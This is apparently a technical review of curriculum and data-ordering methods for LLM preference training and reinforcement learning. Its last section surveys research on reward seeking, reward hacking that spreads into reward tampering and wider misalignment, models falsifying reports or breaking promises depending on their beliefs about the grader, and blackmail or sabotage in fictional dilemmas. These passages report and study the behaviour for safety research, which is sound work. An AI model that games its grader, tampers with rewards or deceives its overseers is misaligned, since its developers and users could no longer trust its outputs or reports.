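A pair's difficulty can also change during training. Huang, Ban and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Batch-Wise Sample Scheduling for Direct Preference Optimization*, tracked 16 pairs over 30,000 steps and found that their relative losses shifted. Gao and colleagues, however, found that models learned 300 held-out pairs in much the same order across 40 runs with different data and model sizes. These findings are compatible because pairs can reach a given margin in a consistent order even if the ranking of their losses changes before and after that point.

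### Easy pairs first

In Curri-DPO (2024), a judge ranks four responses to each prompt from best to worst. The best response is paired with the worst in the first stage of training, the third-best in the second, and the second-best in the last. After each stage, the current policy becomes the new reference model. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) points out that Curri-DPO orders pairs only within a prompt. An easy pair for one prompt may be harder than a hard pair for another.

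Kumar and colleagues instead put all pairs in one order. They have the untrained model answer each prompt and measure whether its answer is closer in meaning to the safe or the unsafe response. Pairs where the model's answer is closer to the safe response come first.

They compared several schedules on roughly 11,000 safety pairs, after removing every pair whose chosen response was unsafe or whose rejected response was safe. All methods used these cleaned pairs and the same number of steps, with one small exception. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses, averaged over three benchmarks and three seeds.

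| Method | Schedule | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Yi-1.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | Random order | 22.2 | 38.1 | 10.3 |
| Sequential | Fixed easy-to-hard order | 16.5 | 34.5 | 7.0 |
| Curri-DPO | Three stages, reference updated | 18.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 |
| Sqrt-Competence | Growing pool, easiest pairs first | 18.3 | 18.8 | 4.6 |
| Staged-Competence | Growing pool within three stages, reference updated | 13.9 | 13.3 | 2.6 |

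The sequential run is the cleanest test of order because only the order changed. It lowered the average rate from 23.5% to 19.3%, less than a third of the full method's reduction. For Qwen, the gain is within the variation between seeds.

The two competence schedules also change how often each pair appears. The eligible share of the data grows with the square root of training time, so the pool contains the easiest half after a quarter of the steps. If each batch is drawn at random from a pool that starts almost empty, a pair at difficulty rank $d$, from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest), appears $2(1-d)$ times as often as under uniform sampling. The easiest pairs appear twice as often, the hardest almost never, and the easier half gets 75% of the draws. Some of the benefit may therefore come from training less on hard pairs.

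Updating the reference model complicates the comparison further. The full method's margins, measured without comparison to any earlier model, grew to about 2.5 times those of standard DPO and jumped at the start of each stage. Kumar and colleagues attribute the jumps to new, harder pairs, but the old pairs could also have caused a jump, because a new reference resets every pair's weight to 0.5. Updating the reference also lets the policy drift further from the original model. A run with the same reference updates and fully random order would have separated these effects.

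### Leaving out the hardest pairs

Gao and colleagues tested whether hard pairs are worth using. They trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a set of about 60,000 pairs, and on a cleaner set of 7,000. When they sorted the pairs from easy to hard, performance declined once training reached the hardest ones. Training on only the easier half of UltraFeedback in random order worked about as well as sorting it, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the hard pairs.

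Gao and colleagues' method, Selective DPO, keeps the easier half of the preference pairs and sorts them by difficulty. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo, it raised Mistral-7B's win rate from 12.5% to 28.9% and Llama-3-8B's from 15.5% to 25.3%. After correction for response length, the gains were 12.0 and 6.7 points. These results may favour the method because the 50% cut-off was chosen using the same AlpacaEval prompts, though with a different judge.

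They argue that the excluded pairs exceed the model's capacity. With the smaller dataset, the best share to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for one with 14 billion. Swapping the labels of the hardest 40% didn't prevent the decline, so they concluded that wrong labels weren't the main cause. But swapping every label helps only if most of them are wrong. If 30% of the hard pairs were mislabelled, it would leave 70% wrong. Correcting labels with a separate reward model is a better test, and it raised length-corrected win rates by less than a percentage point.

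Later results for Selective DPO are less consistent. Pang and colleagues reran it with a different judge, and its length-corrected win rate was slightly below plain DPO's on Llama-3-8B (8.9% against 9.4%) and Mistral-7B (3.9% against 5.1%), but higher on Qwen2.5-7B (3.1% against 2.4%). On an instruction-tuned Llama model it scored 3.3%, against 19.5% for DPO. Huang and colleagues got 41.7% and 40.3% on a similar model, so the 3.3% probably comes from a failed run or unsuitable settings.

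Pang and colleagues argue that small-gap pairs are useful if the loss is changed. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-probabilities, so it can fall even as both responses become less likely. If the chosen response's log-probability falls by 5 and the rejected one's by 25, the margin rises to 2 with $\beta = 0.1$, although the chosen response is now about 150 times less likely. Pairs of nearly identical responses are especially prone to this problem.

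MixDPO applies DPO to the larger-gap pairs, ordered from easy to hard, then uses supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses from the 7,387 pairs with the smallest gaps. On Llama-3-8B, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 9.4% to 14.4%, but the win rate on Arena-Hard fell from 20.4% to 16.6%. When the cut-off sent about half of the pairs to supervised fine-tuning, the AlpacaEval result dropped to 3.8%.

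### Adaptive selection within each batch

A fixed ranking can't adapt to changes in the policy. SamS (Huang et al.) instead selects 32 of the 64 pairs in each batch. The policy first computes its loss on all 64. A small scheduler network then uses the policy's internal activations for each pair to predict the benefit of selecting it, while a second network estimates the error in that prediction and supplies an exploration bonus. The policy updates on the 32 pairs with the highest sum of predicted benefit and bonus.

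The payoff combines two signals. The first is the fall in loss between the current batch and the next, which the policy hasn't yet trained on. It is noisy because the next batch may be easier. The second favours pairs with a large margin and a chosen response to which the policy assigns low probability. Favouring large margins counteracts DPO's weighting, which emphasizes pairs with negative margins, so the scheduler can avoid mislabelled pairs. The scheduler learns from each batch one step later, using losses that training computes anyway.

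The table shows length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rates (%).

| Training | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 26.8 | 40.3 |
| DPO on a random half of each batch | 25.2 | 37.5 |
| SamS | 33.6 | 42.2 |
| Selective DPO | – | 41.7 |
| Selective DPO, then SamS | – | 46.5 |

SamS clearly beat random selection of the same number of pairs. On Llama, it did about as well as Selective DPO, the static filter. SamS took 2.4 hours, close to DPO's 2.3, while Selective DPO took at least 6 because it first trains six extra models. Combining SamS with Selective DPO worked best, which suggests that the two methods remove partly different pairs.

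Huang and colleagues also swapped 20% of the labels in a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on it. DPO's accuracy on test pairs fell from about 64% to 58%, and SamS's fell from 67% to 64%. SamS's advantage doubled from about 3 points to 6, so avoiding bad labels probably accounts for much of its benefit on noisy data.

### Curricula for reward models

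Pair order also matters when preferences train a separate reward model. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model supplies the preference labels instead of people. Lin and colleagues generate pairs of known difficulty, so they don't have to score each pair afterwards. They ask a model for a deliberately good response, a deliberately bad one and ordinary ones. Training has four equal stages:

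| Stage | Pair | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberately good and deliberately bad | Construction |
| 2 | Ordinary and deliberately bad | Construction |
| 3 | Deliberately good and ordinary | Construction |
| 4 | Two ordinary responses | 70-billion-parameter model |

PPO then trains a policy using the reward model. The next table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the policy's response to the starting model's, averaged over harmlessness, helpfulness and summarization.

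| Pairs and order | Gemma, 2B | Llama-3, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs, no curriculum | 83.0 | 87.7 |
| Ordinary pairs, sorted by the reward model being trained | 87.7 | 90.0 |
| Ordinary pairs, sorted by an external reward model | 87.0 | 87.0 |
| Constructed pairs, easy to hard | 91.0 | 93.3 |
| Constructed pairs, stages shuffled | 84.0 | 86.0 |
| Constructed pairs, hard to easy | 79.3 | 81.0 |

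The last three rows use the same data in different orders, and the best scores about 12 points higher than the worst. This is stronger evidence that order matters than the DPO experiments provide. But the shuffled version rearranges whole stages, and Lin and colleagues don't report a run with the usual form of random order, which would mix all four kinds of pair in every batch.

Apart from difficulty, the final stage may also matter because ordinary responses most resemble what the policy writes during PPO. Finishing on them prepares a reward model to score the policy's responses better than finishing on deliberately bad ones, which the policy will rarely produce. Ending a run with easy but ordinary pairs could distinguish the two explanations.

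### Order and data cleaning

If many labels are wrong, an easy-first curriculum may help only because it delays or avoids the bad pairs. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) show how much static curation can achieve without a curriculum. They scored the pairs in five public DPO datasets with an independent reward model. In four of the datasets, the model scored the chosen response higher than the rejected one in only 70–80% of pairs. Some of these disagreements will be the reward model's mistakes, but the datasets contain many doubtful comparisons.

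Their curated dataset, UltraMix, has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO, the best of the originals. It gave higher average scores on all eight models they tested. The steps in its construction show that label quality was only part of the reason:

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| 170,000 pairs, filtered by prompt quality and reward | 54.2 | 60.5 |
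| Plus 17,000 mathematics and code pairs | 55.4 | 61.6 |
| Plus 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs | 56.0 | 62.1 |

Filtering produced 0.2 points of Llama's 2.1-point gain and 0.9 points of Qwen's 2.5-point gain. The rest came after Djuhera and colleagues added pairs from tasks that the filter had cut too heavily. A schedule that drops high-loss pairs could also cut some tasks too heavily, since some may have higher losses than others.

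Kumar and colleagues found that order can still help after the data is cleaned, at least for safety training on two of their three models. For general chat, Gao and colleagues found little benefit from order beyond excluding hard pairs. A fair test of a preference curriculum should therefore compare it with random order on the same cleaned data and check that the curriculum doesn't just sample easy pairs more often.

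### Pairs from the current policy

All these schedules use pairs collected before training. Stored responses often come from other models, so the policy may spend many steps learning to distinguish responses it would never write. Iterative DPO, which Huang and colleagues discuss but don't test, can replace the stored pairs with new ones. In each round, the current policy writes several responses to each prompt, a judge labels them, and the policy trains on the resulting pairs. Other versions, such as Curri-DPO, keep the old pairs and update only the reference model.

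When pairs are freshly sampled from the policy, improvement in the policy changes the data as well as the gradient weights. Suppose the policy answers a certain kind of question correctly with probability $p$. Two fresh answers include one right and one wrong with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 50% at $p = 0.5$ but only 18% at $p = 0.9$. If the judge must choose a winner in the other 82% of cases, its labels will reflect style or chance. A stored pair with one right and one wrong answer keeps that contrast, but its gradient weight falls once the policy has learned it.

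Pairs sampled from the current policy tend to move from large quality gaps to small ones even without a curriculum, and their labels become less reliable as the gaps shrink. Sampling eight answers per prompt instead of two makes a useful pair more likely but takes four times as many rollouts. Larger groups in GRPO involve the same tradeoff. A scheduler can choose prompts in advance, but it can rank or reject pairs only after the policy has generated the answers.

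Regenerating pairs also changes how label errors accumulate. A random mistake in a stored dataset recurs in every epoch, and its weight grows if the policy learns the correct preference elsewhere. With fresh pairs, the judge's random mistakes vary between rounds and tend to average out. Consistent bias remains, so iterative DPO is as exposed to it as iterated RLHF.

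## Curricula against random order in controlled tests

In many of the comparisons so far, the curriculum and the baseline differed in more than data order, and any of the other differences could have produced the gain.

### What a fair comparison keeps equal

The curriculum and random-order runs need the same data pool, and each kind of problem should appear as often in one run as in the other. A schedule that spends extra steps on easy problems changes the mixture as well as the order. An *exposure-matched* baseline isolates the effect of order by drawing each difficulty level as often in total as the curriculum does, but in constant proportions throughout.

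Training runs with the same number of updates can use different amounts of computation, so a fair comparison counts discarded rollouts and any rollouts used to measure difficulty beforehand. Even when the rollout counts match, wall-clock time can differ because harder problems tend to produce longer responses and adaptive controllers often need extra validation runs.

If a curriculum gets more tuning runs than the random-order baseline, it can score higher by luck alone. Suppose order has no effect and repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of three curriculum settings will then beat a single baseline run by 1.7 points on average, and the best of ten by 3.1. Choosing the checkpoint with the best test score has the same effect, especially if one run saves more checkpoints or fluctuates more. Researchers can avoid this by choosing checkpoints on separate validation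 problems or by fixing the final step in advance.

### Speed, final accuracy and reliability

A curriculum can help a model learn faster, reach a higher final accuracy or fail less often. Faster learning can look like higher final accuracy if training stops early. Suppose half of the problems in a pool are easy and half are hard, and the model needs 1,000 groups with mixed rewards to master each half. The hard problems give no mixed groups until the model has mastered the easy ones, and the easy ones give none after that. In random order, half of all groups are useless throughout, so training takes 4,000 groups, while an easy-to-hard order takes 2,000. If both runs stop at 2,000 groups, the random run has mastered only the easy half and the curriculum seems to reach a much higher final accuracy, although the two models would be equally good at 4,000.

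Roy Dipta, Mahbub and Najjar (2026) report a similar pattern in *GanitLLM*. They trained Qwen3 models to solve mathematics problems in Bengali, using supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO. The curriculum moved through 32 levels, based on how many times a 32-billion-parameter model had solved each problem in 32 attempts. At each level, 60% of the problems came from that level and 40% from the others. The table shows accuracy on two benchmarks and the step with the best validation score.

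| Model | MGSM, random | MGSM, curriculum | MSVAMP, random | MSVAMP, curriculum | Best step, random | Best step, curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 77.6% | 76.8% | 76.3% | 76.4% | 2,300 | 600 |
| 1.7B | 53.6% | 52.8% | 66.9% | 66.8% | 7,900 | 2,100 |
| 0.6B | 32.4% | 28.4% | 52.5% | 52.4% | 7,300 | 1,300 |

The curriculum runs reached their best checkpoints about four to six times sooner but were no more accurate. This is an imperfect measure of speed, because a run that peaks early and then declines also has an early best checkpoint. The number of steps needed to reach the same accuracy would be more informative. Labelling the roughly 7,300 training problems also took about 234,000 solutions from the large model, compared with about 293,000 rollouts in a full GRPO run.

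Vijayakumar, Timofte and Ignatov (2026), in *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis*, argue that order mainly affects reliability. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to write code for image classifiers, using increasingly varied examples, and compared this order with one random order of the same five steps. The best scores were similar at most steps. In the random-order run, none of the 15 programs generated in one batch worked, which they call a total failure. But the average score at that step implies a success rate of about 15%, and at that rate all 15 programs would fail by chance 9% of the time. The Countdown study by Pant and colleagues gives better evidence on reliability, because plain GRPO collapsed on two of its four seeds.

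### Synthetic arithmetic and logic puzzles

In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) tested training order on generated problems whose difficulty is known exactly. Chain problems describe how many objects people own, and each inference step uses the result of an earlier one. Sum problems ask for the total of several quantities. In knights-and-knaves puzzles, each character always tells the truth or always lies, and the model must work out which.

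They trained on chains of 1 to 5 steps, sums of 2 to 10 quantities and puzzles with 3 to 6 characters. The tests went up to 18 steps, 19 quantities and 10 characters. The six models had 0.6 to 9 billion parameters and came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Mordig and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions and reinforcement learning, mainly with GRPO. They compared five schedules, shown here for the chain problems:

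| Schedule | Levels in each of six phases | Share of training on the hardest level |
|---|---|---|
| Random | All five throughout | 20% |
| One level at a time, rising | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 | 33% |
| One level at a time, falling | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 1 | 17% |
| Adding harder levels | 1, 1–2, 1–3, 1–4, 1–5, 1–5 | 7% |
| Adding easier levels | 5, 4–5, 3–5, 2–5, 1–5, 1–5 | 41% |

Every schedule had the same number of updates and the same batch size, and the main comparisons used the final epoch instead of the best checkpoint. No curriculum consistently produced higher accuracy than random order with either training method. The next table shows GRPO results on chains of 11 or more steps, more than twice the longest in training. The curriculum in the table is the one that rises one level at a time.

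| Model | Before training | Random order | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

On sums of 16 or more quantities, the curriculum scored 1 or 2 points below random order for both Llama models and the smaller Qwen model. Response lengths hardly differed between schedules. The training method mattered much more than the order of problems. GRPO generally improved accuracy on problems harder than those in training, while supervised fine-tuning sometimes lowered it.

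The schedules differed in order and in the share of training on the hardest chains, which ranged from 7% to 41%, yet none had a consistent advantage. The effects of order and of this share could in principle cancel out, but they would have to do so across many models and tasks.

The tests could still have missed a small benefit. Each result in the table comes from 1,024 problems, so for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model the difference between schedules has a standard error of about 2 points. The error bars come from bootstrap resampling, which doesn't show how much results would vary across repeated training runs. The schedules also used different amounts of computation for the same number of updates, because harder problems have longer prompts.

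Mordig and colleagues say that their results don't cover convergence speed, adaptive schedules, much larger models or other compute budgets. A curriculum could therefore still reach the same accuracy sooner. Real problems are also more ambiguous and varied than synthetic ones.

### Separating order from selection

Huang, Madala and colleagues (2025) show in *RAG-RL* how a gain from selecting training examples can be mistaken for a gain from ordering them. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions from retrieved passages and cite the relevant ones. They made questions harder by adding irrelevant passages. The scores below combine answer and citation accuracy on MuSiQue, a benchmark whose questions require facts from several passages.

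| Training questions | Order | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest level only | – | 46.20 |
| All levels | Easy to hard | 51.14 |
| All levels | Random | 51.07 |
| Half easiest, half hardest | Easiest first | 54.49 |

Including easier questions raised the score by 4.9 points, while sorting them added only 0.07. If Huang and colleagues had compared the sorted run only with training on the hardest level, the whole gain would have looked like an effect of the curriculum. They didn't shuffle the mixture of easiest and hardest questions, so its higher score isn't evidence that order helps either.

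In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that an easy-to-hard order hurt performance. They trained a 107-million-parameter model with GRPO on 220,000 logic tasks about people, objects and events. Mixing all difficulty levels uniformly worked best, followed by training in three successive blocks, then six. They attribute this to forgetting and to the steps the model needs to adapt to each new block. Each result comes from a single training run, and they warn against relying on gaps of a few points.

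They also suggest that earlier positive results, including those for E2H Reasoner, came from studies that didn't fix the total budget. This can't explain the results of the Countdown study, because every method in it had the same number of rollouts.

The clearest evidence that order can matter comes mostly from small models trained from scratch. Shin and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Curriculum Learning as Transport*, tested 33 combinations of task and difficulty measure with ten random seeds each. Their curriculum gradually shifted sampling probability from easy to intermediate to hard levels. Compared with uniform sampling, it raised accuracy on the hardest level by 6.4 points with a small training budget, 6.0 with a medium budget and 3.7 with a large one. Average accuracy over all levels changed by at most 0.5 points.

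An exposure-matched baseline did not reproduce the gains on the hardest level, so those gains depended on order. Reversing the curriculum lowered accuracy on that level in 92 of 99 comparisons. Part of the effect may be recency, because easy-to-hard training ends on the hardest problems and the reverse ends on the easiest. Ending every run with the same period of uniform sampling would test this. Shin and Alvarez-Melis also found much weaker effects when they fine-tuned pretrained models on real data.

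Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, ran supervised fine-tuning on the same 20,000 mathematics examples in different orders. They sorted the examples by each of ten difficulty measures, both easiest first and hardest first, and tested three models on five benchmarks. No order was best in every case. When they sorted by number of reasoning steps, Llama 3.1 8B scored 70.9% on GSM8K with the hardest examples first, 60.4% with the easiest first and 62.5% in random order. On the harder MATH benchmark, easiest first did slightly better than hardest first.

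This design gives 300 comparisons with random order, so some large differences will occur by chance. Each benchmark had 512 questions, which gives a standard error of about 3 points for a difference on GSM8K. A shuffled run that scores low by chance can also make every other order look good. On the ASDiv benchmark, seven of the eight orders based on problem difficulty beat Mistral 7B's shuffled run, including both easy-to-hard and hard-to-easy orders for three of the four difficulty measures. Repeating the shuffled run with other seeds would show whether its low score was typical.

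### Training on the hardest examples

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, studied how to select training problems rather than how to order them. They measured each problem's success rate before training, then trained with GRPO on the easiest, middle or hardest 10%, or on a random 10%. All runs had the same number of prompts, rollouts and updates. The table shows the gain in GSM8K accuracy in percentage points, with the share of groups with mixed rewards in brackets.

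| Model | Easiest | Middle | Random | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 (4%) | 26.7 (25%) | 29.5 (19%) | 34.2 (34%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 (8%) | 24.3 (19%) | 34.9 (18%) | 39.4 (30%) |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 (7%) | 28.5 (23%) | 36.2 (22%) | 37.3 (40%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 (21%) | 39.4 (42%) | 39.4 (39%) | 40.3 (55%) |

The hardest problems worked best for all four models, but they beat random selection by only 1 to 5 points. The largest differences came from the easiest problems, which the stronger models soon solved every time. Across models and tasks, the share of mixed groups explained about two thirds of the variation in gains. This share can't be the only cause, because random selection beat the middle 10% for both Qwen models and Phi-4 despite producing fewer mixed groups. A random sample may cover more kinds of problem.

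Pikus and colleagues also report gains on a puzzle about tracking objects as they change places, but this evidence is weaker because 10% of the puzzle's 125 training problems is only 12. On the 2025 AIME competition, training on the hardest examples beat random selection by one problem out of 15.

Huang and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in RAG-RL. Training on questions that the starting model had solved at least once in eight attempts gave a MuSiQue score of 47.0, against 44.5 for questions it had never solved. The findings are compatible because the "hardest" GSM8K problems were often solvable. Pikus and colleagues estimated difficulty from five attempts, and a model with a 20% chance of solving a problem fails all five about a third of the time. Huang and colleagues suggest that their unsolved questions produced more groups with no gradient. But they also rewarded correct citations,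 so a group without a correct answer could still have mixed rewards and therefore a gradient.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Comparison | Kept equal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mordig and colleagues | Four curricula and random order | Updates | No consistent difference |
| Huang and colleagues (*RAG-RL*) | Sorted and shuffled questions | Pool, exposure, updates | Almost identical scores |
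| Zhu and colleagues | Successive blocks and uniform mixing | Number of tasks | Uniform mixing better |
| Shin and Alvarez-Melis | Easy to hard and constant proportions | Exposure, updates | Curriculum better on the hardest level |
| Jia and colleagues | Reordered fine-tuning data | Examples | Depends on model, test and difficulty measure |
| Roy Dipta and colleagues | Gradual curriculum and random order | Pool | No gain in accuracy, earlier peak |
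| Pikus and colleagues | Hardest and random 10% | Number of prompts, rollouts, updates | Hardest better by 1–5 points on GSM8K |
| Pant and colleagues | Fixed easy-to-hard schedule and plain GRPO | Rollouts | Fewer collapses |

The starting model's success rate alone doesn't explain the pattern. Before training, Llama 3.2 1B solved 59% of sums with up to six quantities but only 4–10% of those with seven to ten. GRPO in random order raised accuracy on the harder group to 94–98%, about the same as with the curriculum, even though easy-first order should help a model that can solve many easy problems but few hard ones. Huang and colleagues' theory of implicit curricula probably explains why. A random batch of 256 problems contained about 28 from each of the nine levels, so it nearly always included some that the model was ready to learn.

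The share of zero-gradient prompts explains the results on selection better than the results on order. Removing these prompts frees computation for others, whereas reordering a fixed pool only changes when each prompt appears. Postponing hard prompts until the model can solve some of them may save computation, but the final accuracy can be the same. Most of the adaptive methods in earlier sections change how often each prompt appears, so their gains don't show that order matters. Most of the gain in the ByteDance ablation also came from selecting prompts.

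The gains that Shin and Alvarez-Melis found on the hardest level shrank with a larger training budget, and curricula for image classifiers also helped most in short runs. But curricula had no consistent advantage in the reinforcement-learning runs on knights-and-knaves puzzles, even though those runs used only about 40 batches.

With too few seeds, a test can show a false gain or miss a real one. If runs vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, reliably detecting a 2-point benefit takes about 16 runs of each schedule. The Countdown study used four, and the GSM8K study by Li and colleagues used three. Zhu and colleagues ran each schedule once, so their ranking of uniform mixing above blocks is as uncertain as many of the positive results.

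## Effects of the schedule on safety and reward seeking

Two schedules can produce models that score equally well but behave differently. A model may get the same score on a coding task whether it solves the problem or rigs the tests. The order and mix of training tasks could therefore affect how often a model cheats, how honestly it reports its work, and whether it still refuses harmful requests.

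### What the mixture reinforces

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes how reinforcement learning can spread a trait that is not itself rewarded. A trait here is any measurable property of a response, such as its length or whether it mentions the tests. The paper's model recovers the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how selection changes a trait in a population. In its simplest form, the equation is the earlier covariance rule for quality under a flawed reward model, applied to any trait. A small update of size $\eta$ changes how often the trait appears by about $\eta\,\text{Cov}(T, A)$, where $T$ is 1 if a response has the trait and 0 otherwise, and $A$ is the advantage.

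Suppose a policy solves a prompt half the time and mentions the tests in 30% of its correct responses and 10% of its wrong ones, or 20% overall. If correct responses have an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1, the covariance between the advantage and mentioning the tests is 0.10. An update with $\eta = 0.1$ then raises the rate by 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.01, to 21%, even though the reward gives no credit for mentioning the tests. Soubki and colleagues found that estimates calculated this way closely matched the measured changes in traits during GRPO training.

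The covariance can differ between domains, so the mixture of prompts can affect whether the trait spreads. If the covariance is +0.10 on coding prompts and −0.05 on chat prompts, and changes in one domain carry over fully to the other, the trait spreads when half of the prompts are coding and declines when a quarter are.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, at fixed compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments (kinds of task, each with its grader). One such strategy is reward seeking, which means acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards, even when users or developers want something else.

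A simplified calculation shows why the variety of training environments could matter. Training can reinforce a strategy only when the model tries it, so under a plain policy gradient, a strategy tried in a small share $p$ of rollouts needs roughly $1/p$ updates, times a constant, to become common. Suppose each environment has its own proper method, which the model tries in 1 of 100 rollouts there, and that in every environment it tries to satisfy the grader in 1 of 10,000 rollouts. Reward seeking then needs 100 times as many updates as a proper method, but it can be reinforced in every environment. With 10 environments, it gets 10 times as many updates as each proper method, so the proper methods become common first. With 1,000 environments, it gets 1,000 times as many and becomes common before they do.

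The toy model in *Physics of RL* gives a similar relationship. The rarer reward seeking is at the start, the more diverse training must be for it to dominate, and the boundary is roughly a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The calculation above depends heavily on the assumption that reward seeking transfers perfectly and proper methods don't transfer at all. A comment on *Physics of RL* points out that arithmetic, which isn't reward seeking, also generalizes well, so variety should favour broadly useful skills too. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that motivations close to reward seeking are at least as plausible as reward seeking itself, so a test for reward seeking alone could miss some of what varied training selects for.

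The order of the environments would also matter in the simplified calculation. If the model trained on the 1,000 environments one at a time, it would learn proper methods for about the first 100 before reward seeking became common. If it trained on all of them in a joint mixture, it would have had only about 10 updates per environment by then and would not have learned the proper method for any of them. This is a reason to test sequential training, but it isn't evidence that sequential training is safer.

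### Measurements of reward seeking

Reward seeking is hard to measure because a reward seeker and a well-intentioned model may give the same answers. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separate the two by changing what the model believes about its grader. They fine-tune two copies of a model on synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and textbooks. One copy learns that graders reward Python list comprehensions and that users prefer for-loops, another way of writing the same operation. The other copy learns the reverse. The measure is

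$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $f$ is the feature (here, comprehensions), $G$ is what the grader rewards, and $D$ is what the other authority prefers. If the first copy writes comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points. A model that sides with users has a negative gap, and a model that ignores both has a gap of zero. Without the opposing authority, a model might write comprehensions simply because it inferred that users like them too.

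Højmark and colleagues applied this test to several checkpoints from one capability-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints. The gap stayed small and fairly flat when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. The model had therefore become more sensitive to graders in particular.

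The same change affected honesty. In one test, the model has to promise not to use a restricted tool and then can't finish the task without it. In another, it faces negative consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports. The model's beliefs about its grader had a large effect on its honesty at the late checkpoint but little effect at the early one.

Two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards served as a check on the method. On comprehensions, the mean gap of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, rose from 33 points to 86 after this training. The gap of the second model, Kimi K2.5, changed far less, which matched Redwood's view that this model had learned hacking less thoroughly.

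The o3 experiment shows that reward seeking grew during one run, but it doesn't test the prediction about variety because it didn't compare different mixtures. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3 before and after RLVR and did not replicate the effect. Olmo's reinforcement learning covered only four domains, which would fit the prediction, but the two runs also differ in model, graders and amount of training. A direct test would train one copy of a model on, say, 10 environments and another on 1,000, with the same compute, and compare their grader gaps.

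### Training on tasks that reward cheating

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained language models on a sequence of increasingly gameable tasks and found that learning to game the earlier tasks could generalize to more serious tampering. The experiment is often described as a curriculum, but showing that the order of the tasks caused the result would require a comparison run with the same tasks shuffled.

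In a later study with more realistic training, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a pretrained model knowledge of hacking strategies through synthetic documents or prompts, then trained it on real Anthropic production environments. Learning to hack these environments could make the model severely misaligned in other ways. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four artificial environments with different loopholes, including one that allows tampering with the reward and one in which the model evaluates itself. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

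The damage doesn't always spread so widely. The essay *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 study in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find. The model cheated on many graded tasks but did no worse than the ordinary model on alignment tests unrelated to hacking or grading. For example, it still refused to help with a terrorist plot. But when the prompt said that the task would be graded and a grader was clearly visible, the model would do things it otherwise refused to do.

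These results fit the o3 measurements, where behaviour also depended on the grader. They don't explain why hacking spread beyond graded tasks in one case but not the other. The essay suggests that a model may treat cheating a grader as part of getting through its training, and so have no reason to behave badly elsewhere. If so, how developers present flawed tasks could matter as much as how many of them are in the training mixture.

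Large-scale reinforcement learning doesn't inevitably lead to hacking. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, the security company Gray Swan measured a hacking rate of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra over 25 scenarios and 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, while several other developers' models had rates above 10%. These figures don't show whether schedules caused the differences. A low rate is also weaker evidence against reward seeking if a model can tell that the test penalizes hacking, since a reward seeker would then avoid hacking too.

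### Which alignment data generalizes

Variety can also make safety training work better. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied which training data stopped Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, where a model could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a colleague. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after further supervised fine-tuning on different data.

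| Additional training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| The same kind of data, larger set | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

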